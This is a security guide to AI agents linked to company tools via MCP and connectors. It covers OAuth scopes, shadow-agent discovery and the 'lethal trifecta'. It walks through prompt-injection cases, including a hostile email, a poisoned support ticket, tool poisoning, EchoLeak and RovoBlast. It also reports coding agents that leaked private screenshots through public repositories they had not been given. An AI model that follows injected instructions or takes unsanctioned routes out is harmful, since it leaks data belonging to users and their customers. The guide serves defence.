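# Securing AI agents connected to company tools and data: Copilot-style assistants and custom internal agents

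## How agent products reach tools and data

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools. A tool is a function that another program provides, such as searching a mailbox, opening a file, querying a database or sending a message. A language model on its own only turns input into output, mostly text, so an agent can act on a company's systems only through the tools and credentials that the surrounding software gives it. Securing an agent therefore mostly means knowing which tools it has, whose permissions it uses and whose text is fed to the model.

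Developers used to write a separate connection for nearly every pairing of AI application and data source. In November 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it, and in December 2025 Anthropic handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation.

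How common agents are depends on what is counted. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey, found that larger companies are moving from experimenting with agents to scaling them much faster than smaller ones. The shares within any single business function are still small. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which dates the survey to 4 May to 8 June 2026, reports that the highest share across respondents from organisations of every size was 12%, for IT. The survey recorded what respondents said about their employers and did not count agents directly.

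Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level. The foundation has an interest in the protocol's success and gave no starting number. One user can also generate many calls, so the figure shows steep growth but not the total number of calls or users. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-facing machines, probed each one, and found 7,973 live MCP servers. Their method could not reach servers on laptops or inside company networks, so the true total must be higher, perhaps much higher.

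Companies' preparation for agents seems to lag behind their use of them. Deloitte surveyed 501 senior US business leaders between April and June 2026, and only 26% thought their risk, security and governance arrangements were ready for agents, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026).

### Three kinds of deployment

The most familiar kind is the Copilot-style assistant, a ready-made agent that a vendor builds into an office or business suite. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the standard example. An employee types a question in a side pane of Outlook or Word, and the assistant looks for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the services that give programs access to an organisation's documents, mail, calendars, meetings and chats. Part of the search uses an index that Microsoft builds automatically from text-based files in SharePoint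 Online, Microsoft's document store. According to Microsoft's *semantic index for copilot*, the index matches by meaning as well as by wording, so a search for one word also finds words with similar meanings. Microsoft states that Copilot shows users only organisational data they have at least permission to view, so this safeguard depends on the files' permissions being set correctly.

Such an assistant can also take actions. Sanfilippo's *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Architecture* describes a user who asks Copilot to open a ticket in Jira, a work-tracking system, for the changes a colleague outlined in his last email. The assistant must find the email, work out what the colleague wants changed, and then create the ticket in a different system.

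On a low-code platform, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an employee assembles an agent from menus and plain-language instructions. Suppose a human-resources team wants an agent that answers questions about leave. Someone gives it access to the folder with the staff handbook, adds a ready-made connection to the personnel database, adds an action that files a leave request, and publishes the agent in the company's chat program. The vendor runs the model and the software around it. The team decides what the agent can read and do. It also decides, often without much thought, which account the agent uses to sign in to the database.

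The last kind is an agent that developers write in code, with their own tool servers. (A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents; an MCP server is one that does so over MCP.) For example, a sales department might want an agent that answers questions from its customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database of customers and their dealings with the firm. The developers choose the model, write the program that runs it, and put a tool server in front of the CRM. They are then responsible for securing every part. Zhou and colleagues found one such CRM server on the open internet. Its owner had meant it for internal use but had not set up authentication, so anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. An attacker could have reached the database directly through the tool server, without deceiving an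 agent.

Low-code agents and agents written in code are both custom agents, meaning the organisation builds them for itself. They differ in how much of the agent's internal workings the organisation can see and change.

### One request, from question to answer

The sales agent is a good example to follow because none of its workings are hidden inside a vendor's product. An account manager asks it which of her customers have had a complaint open for more than a month.

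In MCP, the agent program is the host, the AI application that runs the model and connects to tool servers. Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code are also hosts. For each tool server, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server. In this example, the host has two clients, one for the CRM server and one for a mail server.

First comes discovery. Each client sends its server a request called `tools/list`, and the server replies with a description of every tool it offers. For a complaint search the description might look like this:

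```json
{
  "name": "search_complaints",
  "description": "Find customer complaints by account manager, status and age.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "manager": { "type": "string" },
      "status": { "type": "string" },
      "older_than_days": { "type": "integer" }
    }
  }
}
```

A tool's definition includes its name, a free-text description, and an input schema that lists the values it accepts. The model relies on the description to judge when the tool is useful. Whoever runs the server therefore writes part of what the model reads, which makes it possible to put instructions to the model in a tool's description or output, an attack called tool poisoning.

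The host merges the descriptions from both servers into one list and gives it to the model along with the developers' standing instructions and the account manager's question. The model then chooses a tool by outputting short structured text that names `search_complaints` and fills in her name, the status "open" and the number 30. No request has reached the CRM yet.

The host picks up that text, works out which server offers the tool, and has the right client send a `tools/call` request. The natural place for a human check is just before the request is sent. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that the application show the user a call's inputs before sending them. The protocol cannot make a host ask, however, and a host that runs unattended overnight has nobody to ask. The document does require servers to validate inputs and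 enforce access controls.

The CRM server runs the query and returns the result, usually as text. The host adds this text to the conversation, and the model reads it and either writes an answer or requests another tool call. Several rounds are normal. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a user who asks for help preparing for a meeting, which may require calls to a calendar, Slack, a mailbox and Google Drive.

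Client and server used to exchange an `initialize` message and its reply before the first `tools/list`. The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol dropped this handshake and the session that followed it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries its own protocol version and client details. Older guides and the Model Context Protocol developer overview still describe the handshake. Organisations with a mix of old and new software will probably see both patterns in their logs for some time.

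According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to see into other servers, while the full conversation stays with the host. This separation is useful, but its protection is limited because the results from all the servers still go into the model's input. If a customer types something strange into a complaint form, the model reads it and can then call the mail server, even though the mail server never sees the complaint.

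The security of a tool server depends on where it runs as much as on what it offers. A local server runs on the user's own machine, normally as a process started by the host, as with the file-system server that Claude Desktop launches. It needs no network or login, and it runs with the user's rights, so it can do roughly what the user can on that machine. A remote server runs elsewhere and serves many clients over the web. Sentry, an error-monitoring company, operates one on its own platform. Zhou and colleagues place a local server inside the same trust boundary as the host, but say a remote server has the same authentication and access-control needs as any other web application.

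Agents can also connect to tools and data without MCP. Vendors have their own connectors. Microsoft offers ready-made and custom ones that bring content from outside services into Microsoft Graph, where Copilot can find it. Agent-to-agent protocols such as Agent2Agent let one agent pass a task to another instead of calling a tool. In each case, a model receives text from another system, and access depends on somebody's credentials.

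### Tokens, scopes and accounts

The CRM server usually accepts or rejects a call based on the credential sent with it.

OAuth is a standard that lets a user allow one application to act on another service through limited, revocable tokens. If the account manager gave the agent her password instead, the agent could do everything she can for as long as the password worked. With OAuth, the application sends her browser to the service's own login page, where she signs in without the application seeing her password. The service then shows her what access the application is requesting. If she agrees, the service sends the application a one-time code, which the application exchanges for an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to each later call. An extra step called PKCE protects this exchange. The application generates a secret at the start and must present it to redeem the code,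 so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot use it.

The token carries scopes, which list the operations it permits. For example, a token might allow reading a calendar but not changing it. MCP also allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. The model is unlikely to call a tool that isn't listed, but the server still has to check every call.

With delegated access, the agent can do only what both the user's permissions and its token's scopes allow. If the account manager may see only her own region's customers, the agent can read only those customers' records, even if its token has a scope for reading all CRM records. If she may delete records but the token's scope covers only reading, the agent cannot delete them. Copilot's rule about view permission is an example of delegated access.

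A service account, by contrast, is a non-human account whose rights are the same whoever is using the agent. In the human-resources example, suppose the connection signs in to the personnel database with a service account that can read every employee's file. An apprentice who asks about leave then has the same access to the database as the head of the department. Only a check in the agent or the tool server stops the apprentice from reading the director's sick notes, and that check is weak if it is just a sentence in the model's instructions. The database's log will also show the service account's name instead of the apprentice's. Service accounts still have proper uses, especially for jobs that run when no user is present.

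Of the 7,973 MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues found on the open internet, 30% used OAuth, 29% relied on a fixed token or key, and 41% exposed their tools with no authentication. The last figure is probably less serious than it sounds, because most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations. It is also partly explained by MCP's history, since the protocol did not require authentication at first and its rules have changed several times since.

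A remote tool server often sits between the agent and another service, such as GitHub or Slack. It accepts the agent's token and holds a second token for that service. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found this arrangement in 81 of them. The service receives only the tool server's request, so it relies on the tool server to have checked who was asking.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

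All of these checks settle whether a credential permits an action. None of them can establish whether the user wanted it.

Suppose Alice, who works in finance, asks her assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant has delegated access to her mailbox and files, with scopes for reading both and for sending mail. One message is from a stranger posing as a supplier. The stranger asks an ordinary question about an invoice, then adds a paragraph asking the assistant to find the company's list of supplier bank details and send it to the stranger's address.

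The mail tool returns the message, and the host adds it to the conversation like any other result. If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, it issues requests to search files and then send an email. Both requests carry Alice's valid token and fall within its scopes, so the services carry them out, which is correct given the information available to them. The stranger gets the list without stealing a password or breaking into a server.

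Prompt injection occurs when a model reads text in content such as an email and follows it as an instruction. It often occurs together with an older problem called the confused deputy, in which a program with legitimate rights is induced to use them for someone who lacks them. Either can also occur alone. For example, an injected sentence that only makes a summary false doesn't misuse any access rights, and a tool server in the middle of a chain can become a confused deputy through an error in its OAuth handling, with no model involved.

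Delegated access limits the damage here to what Alice can reach, which is safer than using a service account with access to the whole file store. It does not prevent the theft, because Alice is allowed to read that list.

Developers tell the model to ignore instructions in emails, and this helps somewhat. But the model receives the developers' instructions, Alice's question, the tool descriptions and the stranger's message as one run of text. Hosts label the parts, and AI companies train their models to give some parts more weight than others. This training produces a tendency that is strong in most cases and weaker in some, and an attacker can keep rewording a message until the tendency fails. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which a value typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can dependably prevent this by sending the command and the value through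 separate channels, so that the database never interprets the value as a command, but a language model has no second channel of that kind.

Even with better labelling, an agent could not ignore every request in an email, because users often want it to act on them. In Sanfilippo's example, the user tells Copilot to open a ticket for the changes in Jim's message, so the content of the ticket has to come from Jim. The model has to judge which requests the user would endorse, and a capable attacker will write a request that looks like one of those.

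EchoLeak, a real vulnerability that researchers disclosed in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, also involved an attack that began with an email from outside the company. Whoever deploys an agent should assume that some hostile text will reach the model and that the model will sometimes follow it. When that happens, the limits that still hold are those that ordinary software enforces outside the model: the permissions attached to the token, the list of available tools, and the approval that the host requires before a message leaves the company.

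## Finding the agents and connections an organisation already has

An organisation can restrict only the agents it knows about, whether by narrowing a token's scopes, shortening a tool list or requiring approval. A shadow agent, one in use that the organisation has not recorded or approved, keeps whatever access its builder gave it. Securing agents therefore starts with an inventory of the agents, the tool servers they call and the accounts they use.

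### How many agents go unrecorded

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed IT and security professionals online in January 2026. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents had discovered unknown, or "shadow", agents in the past year, while 68% were highly confident in their visibility of the agents they had. The survey had 418 respondents, 41% of whom had discovered shadow agents more than once (Cloud Security Alliance press release, 2026).

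In the survey, 82% of enterprises reported having found an agent they hadn't known about, but the release's headline describes them as having unknown agents. An agent found last year is no longer unknown, and the survey could not measure how many remain. The accounts also describe the finding differently. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) refers to an agent "or workflow" that security or IT had not known about, which could include fairly ordinary automation. Simko's *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the agents were created entirely without the knowledge of security, IT or governance teams.

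Simko was writing for Token Security, which sells software that discovers agents. The company paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, but the Cloud Security Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. They attribute the gap between 68% and 82% to misplaced confidence, but thorough searching could also explain it, because it gives a team good visibility and uncovers more agents. A second alliance survey, for the agent-security vendor Zenity, found that 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, a range too wide to be very informative.

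Counts from machines avoid some of these problems. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a security vendor's figures for nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Developers are not typical employees, and the vendor also has an interest in the result. Still, a company's first serious search seems likely to find something.

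The first survey's most useful result for planning that search is where respondents found unknown agents. The most common places were internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and language-model platforms with custom assistants and plugins (47%), followed by business software with built-in automation (40%) and developer-created workflows (40%).

### Six places to look, in order

Vendor admin consoles are the place to start because they take the least work. In Microsoft's Defender portal, an administrator can list agents that staff built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft Foundry, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, according to Microsoft's *AI agent inventory*. For Copilot Studio agents, the organisation needs either an Agent 365 licence or two other licences together, and it must also opt in to preview features. An empty list may only mean that nobody has switched the feature on.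 A console also misses agents on platforms it does not cover and agents that developers run on their own servers. The search has to include every business product that lets users build automations, such as the CRM and ticketing systems.

The second place to look is the identity provider, the service through which staff sign in to company applications. It records OAuth grants, which show who allowed which application to act on which service, and with what scopes. An agent that runs entirely in an outside company's cloud leaves nothing on a laptop, but if an employee connected it to her work mailbox, the grant should appear here. Reviewers should sort the grants by scope, because a little-known meeting assistant that can read and send all of a user's mail deserves attention before a popular one that can only read calendars. They should also take the scopes from the grant itself, because Cloud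 Security Alliance's *Shadow AI Agents* warns that an agent's permissions often exceed what the employee realises she granted.

Grants do not cover agents that use a fixed key, a password or no authentication. Zhou and colleagues found that most internet-facing MCP servers worked in one of these ways. Services such as GitHub and Slack may also keep grants in their own settings, which an administrator must check separately.

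Next come employees' machines, where the evidence is in configuration files and running processes. Canale and Soulis give the usual locations of the files that declare MCP servers:

| Host | Configuration file |
|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | `%APPDATA%\Claude\claude_desktop_config.json` |
| Claude Code | `~/.claude.json` |
| Codex | `~/.codex/config.toml` |
| Cursor | `~/.cursor/mcp.json` |
| Visual Studio Code and GitHub Copilot | `mcp.json` |
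| Many hosts, for a single project | `.mcp.json` or `.vscode/mcp.json` in the project's folder |

Commercial tools can collect this information across many machines. GitGuardian's *Agent and MCP inventory* describes a command that parses the configuration files on each machine. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in public MCP configuration files in 2025, so an in-house collection script should record that a key exists without copying its value.

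Microsoft Defender detects supported local agents and MCP configurations on devices the organisation has enrolled (Microsoft, *Local agent discovery overview*). Microsoft says it supports more than 20 agents across Windows and macOS. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) described the Windows feature in June as a preview that would require Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 licences. Products like this match agents against a list that changes over time. An early version of *Agent Shadow AI*, Microsoft's guide to a related page in the Microsoft 365 admin center, covered only OpenClaw. By the time Canale and Soulis wrote, the page's list also included ChatGPT Desktop, Ollama, OpenCode and Claude Desktop. A clean result therefore covers only the agents the product could detect on that date, so it helps to check what was on the list before relying on that result.

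A search of code repositories can find some agents that other methods miss, including custom agents that nobody has deployed yet. Signs of an agent are project-level MCP files, packages that call model services, agent frameworks, and build pipelines that start an agent. The search will not find low-code agents or uncommitted scripts, and finding an agent's code does not prove that anyone runs it.

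Network logs show connections to model providers and remote tool servers. Microsoft has added categories for both to the catalogue that its cloud-discovery product uses to recognise traffic. Canale and Soulis say the catalogue lists more than 31,000 applications, and the product cannot discover an application outside it. They also note that the log normally shows a connection without the program that opened it, so an approved application and an employee's script look alike if they call the same provider. A model running on a laptop produces no outside traffic, and a laptop on a home network may bypass the company's proxy. A relay service, which forwards requests to a model under its own domain name, hides the provider.

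The last source is the staff. They can explain what an agent is for and may mention one that no scan could reach, but they may also keep quiet. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI, and 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. Promising not to punish staff for registering an agent will probably bring in more answers than reminding them of the policy again.

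The results will overlap, since one agent can have an OAuth grant, a configuration file and a line in the proxy log. Defender treats each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, a sensible way to merge endpoint findings. Tool servers can be matched by package name or network address. The entries to investigate first are those with no match, such as regular traffic to a model provider from a laptop with no known agent.

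### Why software inventory misses a local tool server

Suppose an analyst named Dana wants Claude Desktop to read a folder of reports. She adds this to its configuration file:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "reports": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": [
        "-y",
        "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
        "C:\\Users\\dana\\Reports"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

When Claude Desktop next starts, it reads the file and runs `npx`, a package runner that comes with the Node.js runtime. `npx` downloads the server's package from a public registry into a cache if it is not already on the machine, then starts the server under `node.exe`. `uvx` does the same for servers written in Python. Claude Desktop and the server exchange messages through the server process's standard input and output.

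Ordinary inventory software looks for installed products by checking the Windows registry and files on disk. Dana didn't run an installer, so the server isn't listed among the installed programs. It runs as a Node.js process, and Node.js is a legitimate program that developers use for many other jobs. The process's command line contains the package's name, but only while the server is running. The lasting evidence is a few lines of text in Dana's user profile.

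A project-level file is even easier to overlook, because it sits in whichever folder the developer chose for the project and can spread to every colleague who copies the repository. Coding agents can also install servers, sometimes deprecated ones, without a person choosing them.

### What a detector on the laptop can find

Canale and Soulis built an open-source Windows program, Agent Detector, and tested it in November 2026. They sort the software it looks for into nine classes:

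- command-line coding agents
- desktop agents
- code editors built around AI
- assistants added to other editors
- programs that run models locally
- AI browsers and browser extensions
- programming frameworks for agents
- home-made agents
- supporting infrastructure, such as MCP servers

Agents running on a Windows computer can leave evidence in six layers: the software's identity, its running processes, its network connections, installation records, configuration, and Windows' execution history. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, left traces in all six on a test machine. A short home-made Python agent left traces in two: a connection to a model service and a command shell it had started.

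Few office programs hold a web connection open while running commands, but many programs on a developer's machine do, so that behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent there. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they behave the same way but differ in identity, which includes the names of the services they contact. For example, one script might contact a model while an otherwise identical script contacts a package index. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm on its twin.

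Agent Detector therefore combines the two. Its main rule flags a process that connects to a known model service and has started a shell or interpreter, either directly or through one other process. It recognises services and products using a catalogue of 184 service entries and 39 tools. It also checks configuration files, installed software and execution history. It is meant to run every hour with full system rights, and a scan took about 154 milliseconds in the tests. It does not read prompts or block anything. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge.

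For the test, the researchers wrote 12 synthetic agents that contacted real services, mostly with invalid keys, and ran harmless commands. They added three AI components that were not full agents and nine benign workloads, including three behavioural twins and ordinary jobs such as installing a package. They ran everything five times as a standard user and five times as an administrator, on one laptop. For comparison they used a detector that knew only product file names and two that knew only behaviour. A detection counted if it occurred in most of the five runs. These are the standard-user results:

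| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | False alarms (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Product file names only | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, script runtimes only | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural detectors flagged all three twins and a package installation. Agent Detector also found all three components. When run as administrator, it found 11 of the 12 agents, again with no false alarms.

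Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the perfect score overstates how well the program finds agents. Two of the 12 agents appeared in only three of the five runs. The researchers had also corrected the program after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases, so those cases no longer test it independently. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of agents found runs from 74% to 100%.

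The scans also ran within seconds of each agent starting, when detection is easiest. Many model providers use content-delivery networks, shared servers that carry traffic for many companies, so an address alone does not identify the provider. Agent Detector has to look in the machine's DNS cache, a short-lived record of which names recently led to which addresses. In a separate experiment, repeated three times, four agents kept their connections open for six minutes, and the program could not identify any of the connections after 295 seconds. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent. Another agent that connected only intermittently appeared in 15 of 40 scans run at random times.

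The program missed some agents completely. One ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. Another used a relay that was missing from the catalogue, and a third ran inside Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, which keeps its processes in a separate virtual machine. The program also reads MCP configuration only from the user's profile, so it misses servers declared in a project-level file. The repository search can find those if the developer has committed the file. To catch short-lived scripts, Canale and Soulis suggest continuously logging processes and name lookups, but they did not test this. Detecting attacks on an agent already in the inventory requires different monitoring.

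The results from this one laptop suggest that a periodic scan finds commercial products fairly well but home-made agents only some of the time. The researchers have not yet run a field study, so it is unknown how often the scan would raise false alarms across a company.

### How Microsoft's IT department keeps its list

Microsoft has published a first-hand account of how its IT and security teams govern MCP servers, but nobody outside the company has checked it. Microsoft also sells some of the products it describes.

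Teams choose tool servers from a vetted catalogue. Anyone who connects to an unapproved server receives a notice and a way to register it. Before approval, the server's owner declares its tools, the data it touches, how callers authenticate and where it runs. Reviewers compare the declaration with the server's manifest, then connect as a client would and save a copy of the tool descriptions. They also test for prompt injection and tool poisoning. The server enters the catalogue only after security, privacy and responsible-AI reviews, and a later change to its tool descriptions triggers another review. Repeating the review after such changes is worth copying, because approval of a tool that reads records should not carry over if the tool can later delete them.

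Microsoft's "goal state" is to find unregistered (shadow) servers by combining evidence from endpoints, repositories, build pipelines, code editors, the gateway and low-code platforms. It is also still working towards a system that would create a draft entry for an unknown server, notify the likely owner and block direct calls until the review is complete. Microsoft reports that shadow servers are declining and reviews are moving faster. Its account is a good source of procedures to try, but without figures it is weak evidence of how well they work.

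### One record, field by field

A smaller organisation can start with a spreadsheet. The sales agent that looks up old complaints might have this record, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of sales operations; the CRM developer is deputy |
| Purpose | Tell account managers which of their customers have long-open complaints |
| Identity | Delegated access as the account manager; scopes for reading the CRM and sending mail |
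| Tools | `search_complaints` on the CRM server; `send_message` on the mail server |
| Data | Customer names, contact details and complaint text, some of it written by customers |
| Outbound routes | Email to any address; model requests to the provider's service |
| Version | Agent 1.4; CRM server 2.0; mail server 3.1; the model's exact name |
| Last use | 14 September 2026, from the CRM server's log |
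| Review date | 14 December 2026, or earlier if a tool, scope or owner changes |

Discovery tools can supply some of this information. Microsoft's *Discover local AI agents* lists an agent's version, process, device, user and configured MCP servers, and whether it is set to approve its own actions. Microsoft (2026) announced that, from June 2026, Defender would link each agent to the cloud resources its identities can reach. A person usually has to supply the owner and purpose. The user named in a scan may only have installed the agent, so it helps to ask who would be responsible if it sent the wrong email.

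The identity field should give the actual account and scopes, because "uses OAuth" doesn't show whether the agent can read one region's customers or all of them. Tool names should come from the server's own list, since a developer's description may be out of date. The data field should note any text that outsiders can write, because of the risk of prompt injection. Outbound routes include less obvious ones, such as a ticket that a supplier can read. Dana's configuration doesn't specify a version, so her entry should give the version actually running and note that the configuration doesn't fix it.

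An organisation needs a log of actual requests to tell when an agent was last used. A running process is poor evidence that an agent is still needed. When Canale and Soulis scanned their machine as administrator, they found two background services of AI applications that ran whether or not anyone used the application.

The review date gives the organisation an occasion to remove agents, which few seem to do systematically. Only 21% of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents had a formal process for retiring them. Canale and Soulis show why this could matter more for agents than for older unapproved software. If X is the number of unapproved scripts, servers and automations in month t, their model gives the number in the next month as

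X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρA(t)

Here A is the number of employees using unapproved agents, and ρ is the number of new items each of them creates a month. The organisation retires a share δ of the existing items. A share φ of the items can create others without a person's help, at a monthly rate σ. If σφ is greater than δ, the total grows exponentially, even if no more employees start using agents. Nobody has measured σ, so the model cannot predict whether this will happen at a real company. In the model, finding agents without retiring any leaves the growth unchanged.

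If no owner confirms at the review date that an agent is still needed, the organisation should revoke the agent's tokens and keys before deleting its files, because those credentials can still work after the program is deleted.

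## Working out what each agent can read, change and send

An inventory record lists an agent's account, scopes and tools. From these, a reviewer can work out the agent's reach, meaning everything it can read, change or send with its credentials and tools. Reach is an upper limit on the harm a misled agent can do, so it is a good guide to which agents need attention first.

### Calculating reach

It is easiest to take one connection at a time. Under delegated access, let U stand for everything the user may do in the connected service, down to individual records, and S for everything the token's scopes permit. The agent's reach is the overlap of the two:

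R = U ∩ S

U differs from user to user. AdminDroid, a vendor of Microsoft 365 management tools, points out that an application inherits very broad rights when a global administrator uses it. It therefore makes sense to calculate reach for both an ordinary user and the most privileged person who uses the agent.

Under a service account, reach is the account's rights, A, whoever asks:

R = A

An application permission works without a signed-in user. In Microsoft's example, the application permission `Calendars.ReadWrite` lets a program create, read, change and delete events in every calendar in the organisation. The delegated permission of the same name limits the program to what the signed-in user may do, so a reviewer has to note each permission's type as well as its name.

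Tools can narrow an agent's reach further. If the sales agent's token can read the whole CRM but its only CRM tool searches complaints, the agent can read only complaints. How much a tool narrows reach depends on its design. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) contrasts a tool on Snowflake's official server that runs any database query with a purpose-built one that returns revenue for a chosen month. The query tool hardly narrows reach, because it lets the agent do nearly everything the database account may do.

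Someone who steals the agent's token can skip the tools and call the service directly. The record should therefore list separately what the agent can do through its tools and what anyone could do with the token alone.

An agent with several connections has the combined access of all of them. If it can read a file that contains a password, the reviewer also counts whatever that password opens, including any further passwords stored there. The reviewer repeats this step until it turns up nothing new.

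### Four lists for each agent

The reviewer can then sort the findings into four lists:

- **Private data:** anything the agent can read that the company would not publish
- **Untrusted text:** anything the agent reads that an outsider could have written, even in part
- **Powers to change things:** records, files, settings, payments and messages
- **Outbound routes:** every way that information can leave

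People often leave sources off the list of untrusted text because they consider who owns a system instead of who can write to it. A company owns its CRM, but customers write the complaints in it. The agent's memory can also belong on the list. In an experiment in *Scan Before You Install* (2026), an instruction in a GitHub issue later reached the model again through stored conversation history.

Outbound routes are harder to list. Email and chat are obvious, but Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool that makes a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image or shows a link for the user to click. The data can be included in the web address, which the attacker's server then records.

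A research feature can have the same effect. Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, could read a company's Jira, Confluence and connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365, and it had a built-in agent that browsed the open web. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* describes how researchers at the security company Varonis used that agent to send internal content out. They put their instructions in a link that filled in Rovo's chat box when the victim clicked it, so the link was a source of untrusted text. Atlassian has since fixed the flaw.

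Agents sometimes send data by a route that nobody gave them. Developers often attach screenshots to proposed code changes, but GitHub's command-line tool could not do this for private repositories. Coding agents worked around this by putting the images in public repositories and linking to them. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* reports that Glow, a security firm, traced more than 13,000 exposed images to this workaround. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under a developer's own username, where a check of the company's GitHub account would have missed them. Any agent that can run commands and connect to the internet should be listed as able to send data anywhere.

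### The lethal trifecta

Willison, a programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", named one combination of these entries the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing. An agent with access to private data and email but no exposure to untrusted content never receives the instruction, and an agent that reads hostile web pages but has no access to private data can't send any to the attacker.

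One tool server can supply all three. In Willison's example, GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that others can see. More often, the three come from separate connections. Errico and colleagues describe a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two work-tracking systems, email and customer support. Each connection is reasonable for her job, but together they allow instructions in a customer's support ticket to reach an agent that can query the warehouse and send email.

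Approving tools one at a time does not catch this. A reviewer can correctly approve a file reader because it cannot send data out, and a mail sender because it cannot read private data. But the host gives both tools to the same model, which can copy the output of one into the input of the other. The permissions cannot prevent this, because permission to read data does not limit where the agent then sends it. In the experiment in *Scan Before You Install*, the agent was allowed to read its conversation history and to send Slack messages. Neither permission meant that the user wanted the history sent to a recipient an attacker had named.

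Tools that could be used in such a theft are common. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers and classed 1,062 of them (8.7%) as usable for taking in the hostile text, collecting private data or sending it out. These tools were spread over 370 servers, 27.2% of the total. Someone who installs several popular servers could easily end up with tools for all three steps without noticing.

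*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often pairing agent skills produces a dangerous combination of capabilities. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. Of 1,520 skills from a public registry called ClawHub, 651 contained none of ten dangerous combinations on their own. The researchers paired these 651 with each other, and an automatic check found a dangerous combination in 22.25% of the 211,575 pairs.

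That figure greatly overstates the real risk, because the check looked for patterns in text and code and could mistake a mention of a capability for the capability itself. A human review of 200 sampled matches implied that about 18% of all matches were genuine. The researchers roughly estimate that 4% of pairs, or about 8,600, carry a real risk. Even this lower rate matters to a company whose agents have many skills, since ten skills make 45 pairs.

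Having the capabilities also does not mean that a model will misuse them. In 27 trials with hidden instructions, none of the three Claude models that Wang and colleagues tested attempted the forbidden action. In another experiment, six models from other vendors were asked directly to download and run a file. They complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials, compared with 11 of 18 when the risky pair was present. The skills determined what an agent could do, but whether it tried depended on the request and the model. Reach is therefore a poor predictor of how often attacks succeed, but knowing it is still useful because an attacker can try many wordings and needs only one to work.

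### Harm that needs no way out

The trifecta covers data theft, but an agent that can delete, pay or approve things can do serious damage without sending data to anyone. Errico and colleagues counted more than 90 tools on GitHub's official server, including ones that delete files and the logs of automated jobs. A misled agent with those tools could destroy work and some of the evidence, even without access to private data.

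Several of the ten combinations in Wang and colleagues' study also need no outbound connection. One pairs reading a program's environment settings, which often include credentials, with starting new processes, and could give an attacker greater privileges. Reviewers upheld 9 of the 20 matches they sampled for this combination, the highest share for any of the ten.

The test also assumes an attacker, but the screenshot leak involved no hostile text, only agents trying to finish their work. The list of what an agent can change therefore needs a separate review that covers, for each entry, the worst a single call could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how soon somebody would notice. An agent that can alter a supplier's bank details may deserve more concern than one that can leak the supplier's phone number.

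### An invented example: the support agent

Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances has 12,000 customers and builds an agent to answer support tickets. The agent reads a ticket, looks up the customer's record in a database and replies by email. It has the full trifecta because it can read private data, receives text from outsiders and can send data out of the company.

The developers first connect the agent through a service account that can read the whole customer table. An attacker files a ticket about a broken kettle and adds an instruction to collect other customers' details and email them to him. If the model follows it, he could get all 12,000 records. If the lookup tool returns at most 50 records per call, the agent would need 240 calls to copy the table. That gives a monitoring system more chance to detect the copying, but the agent can still read every record.

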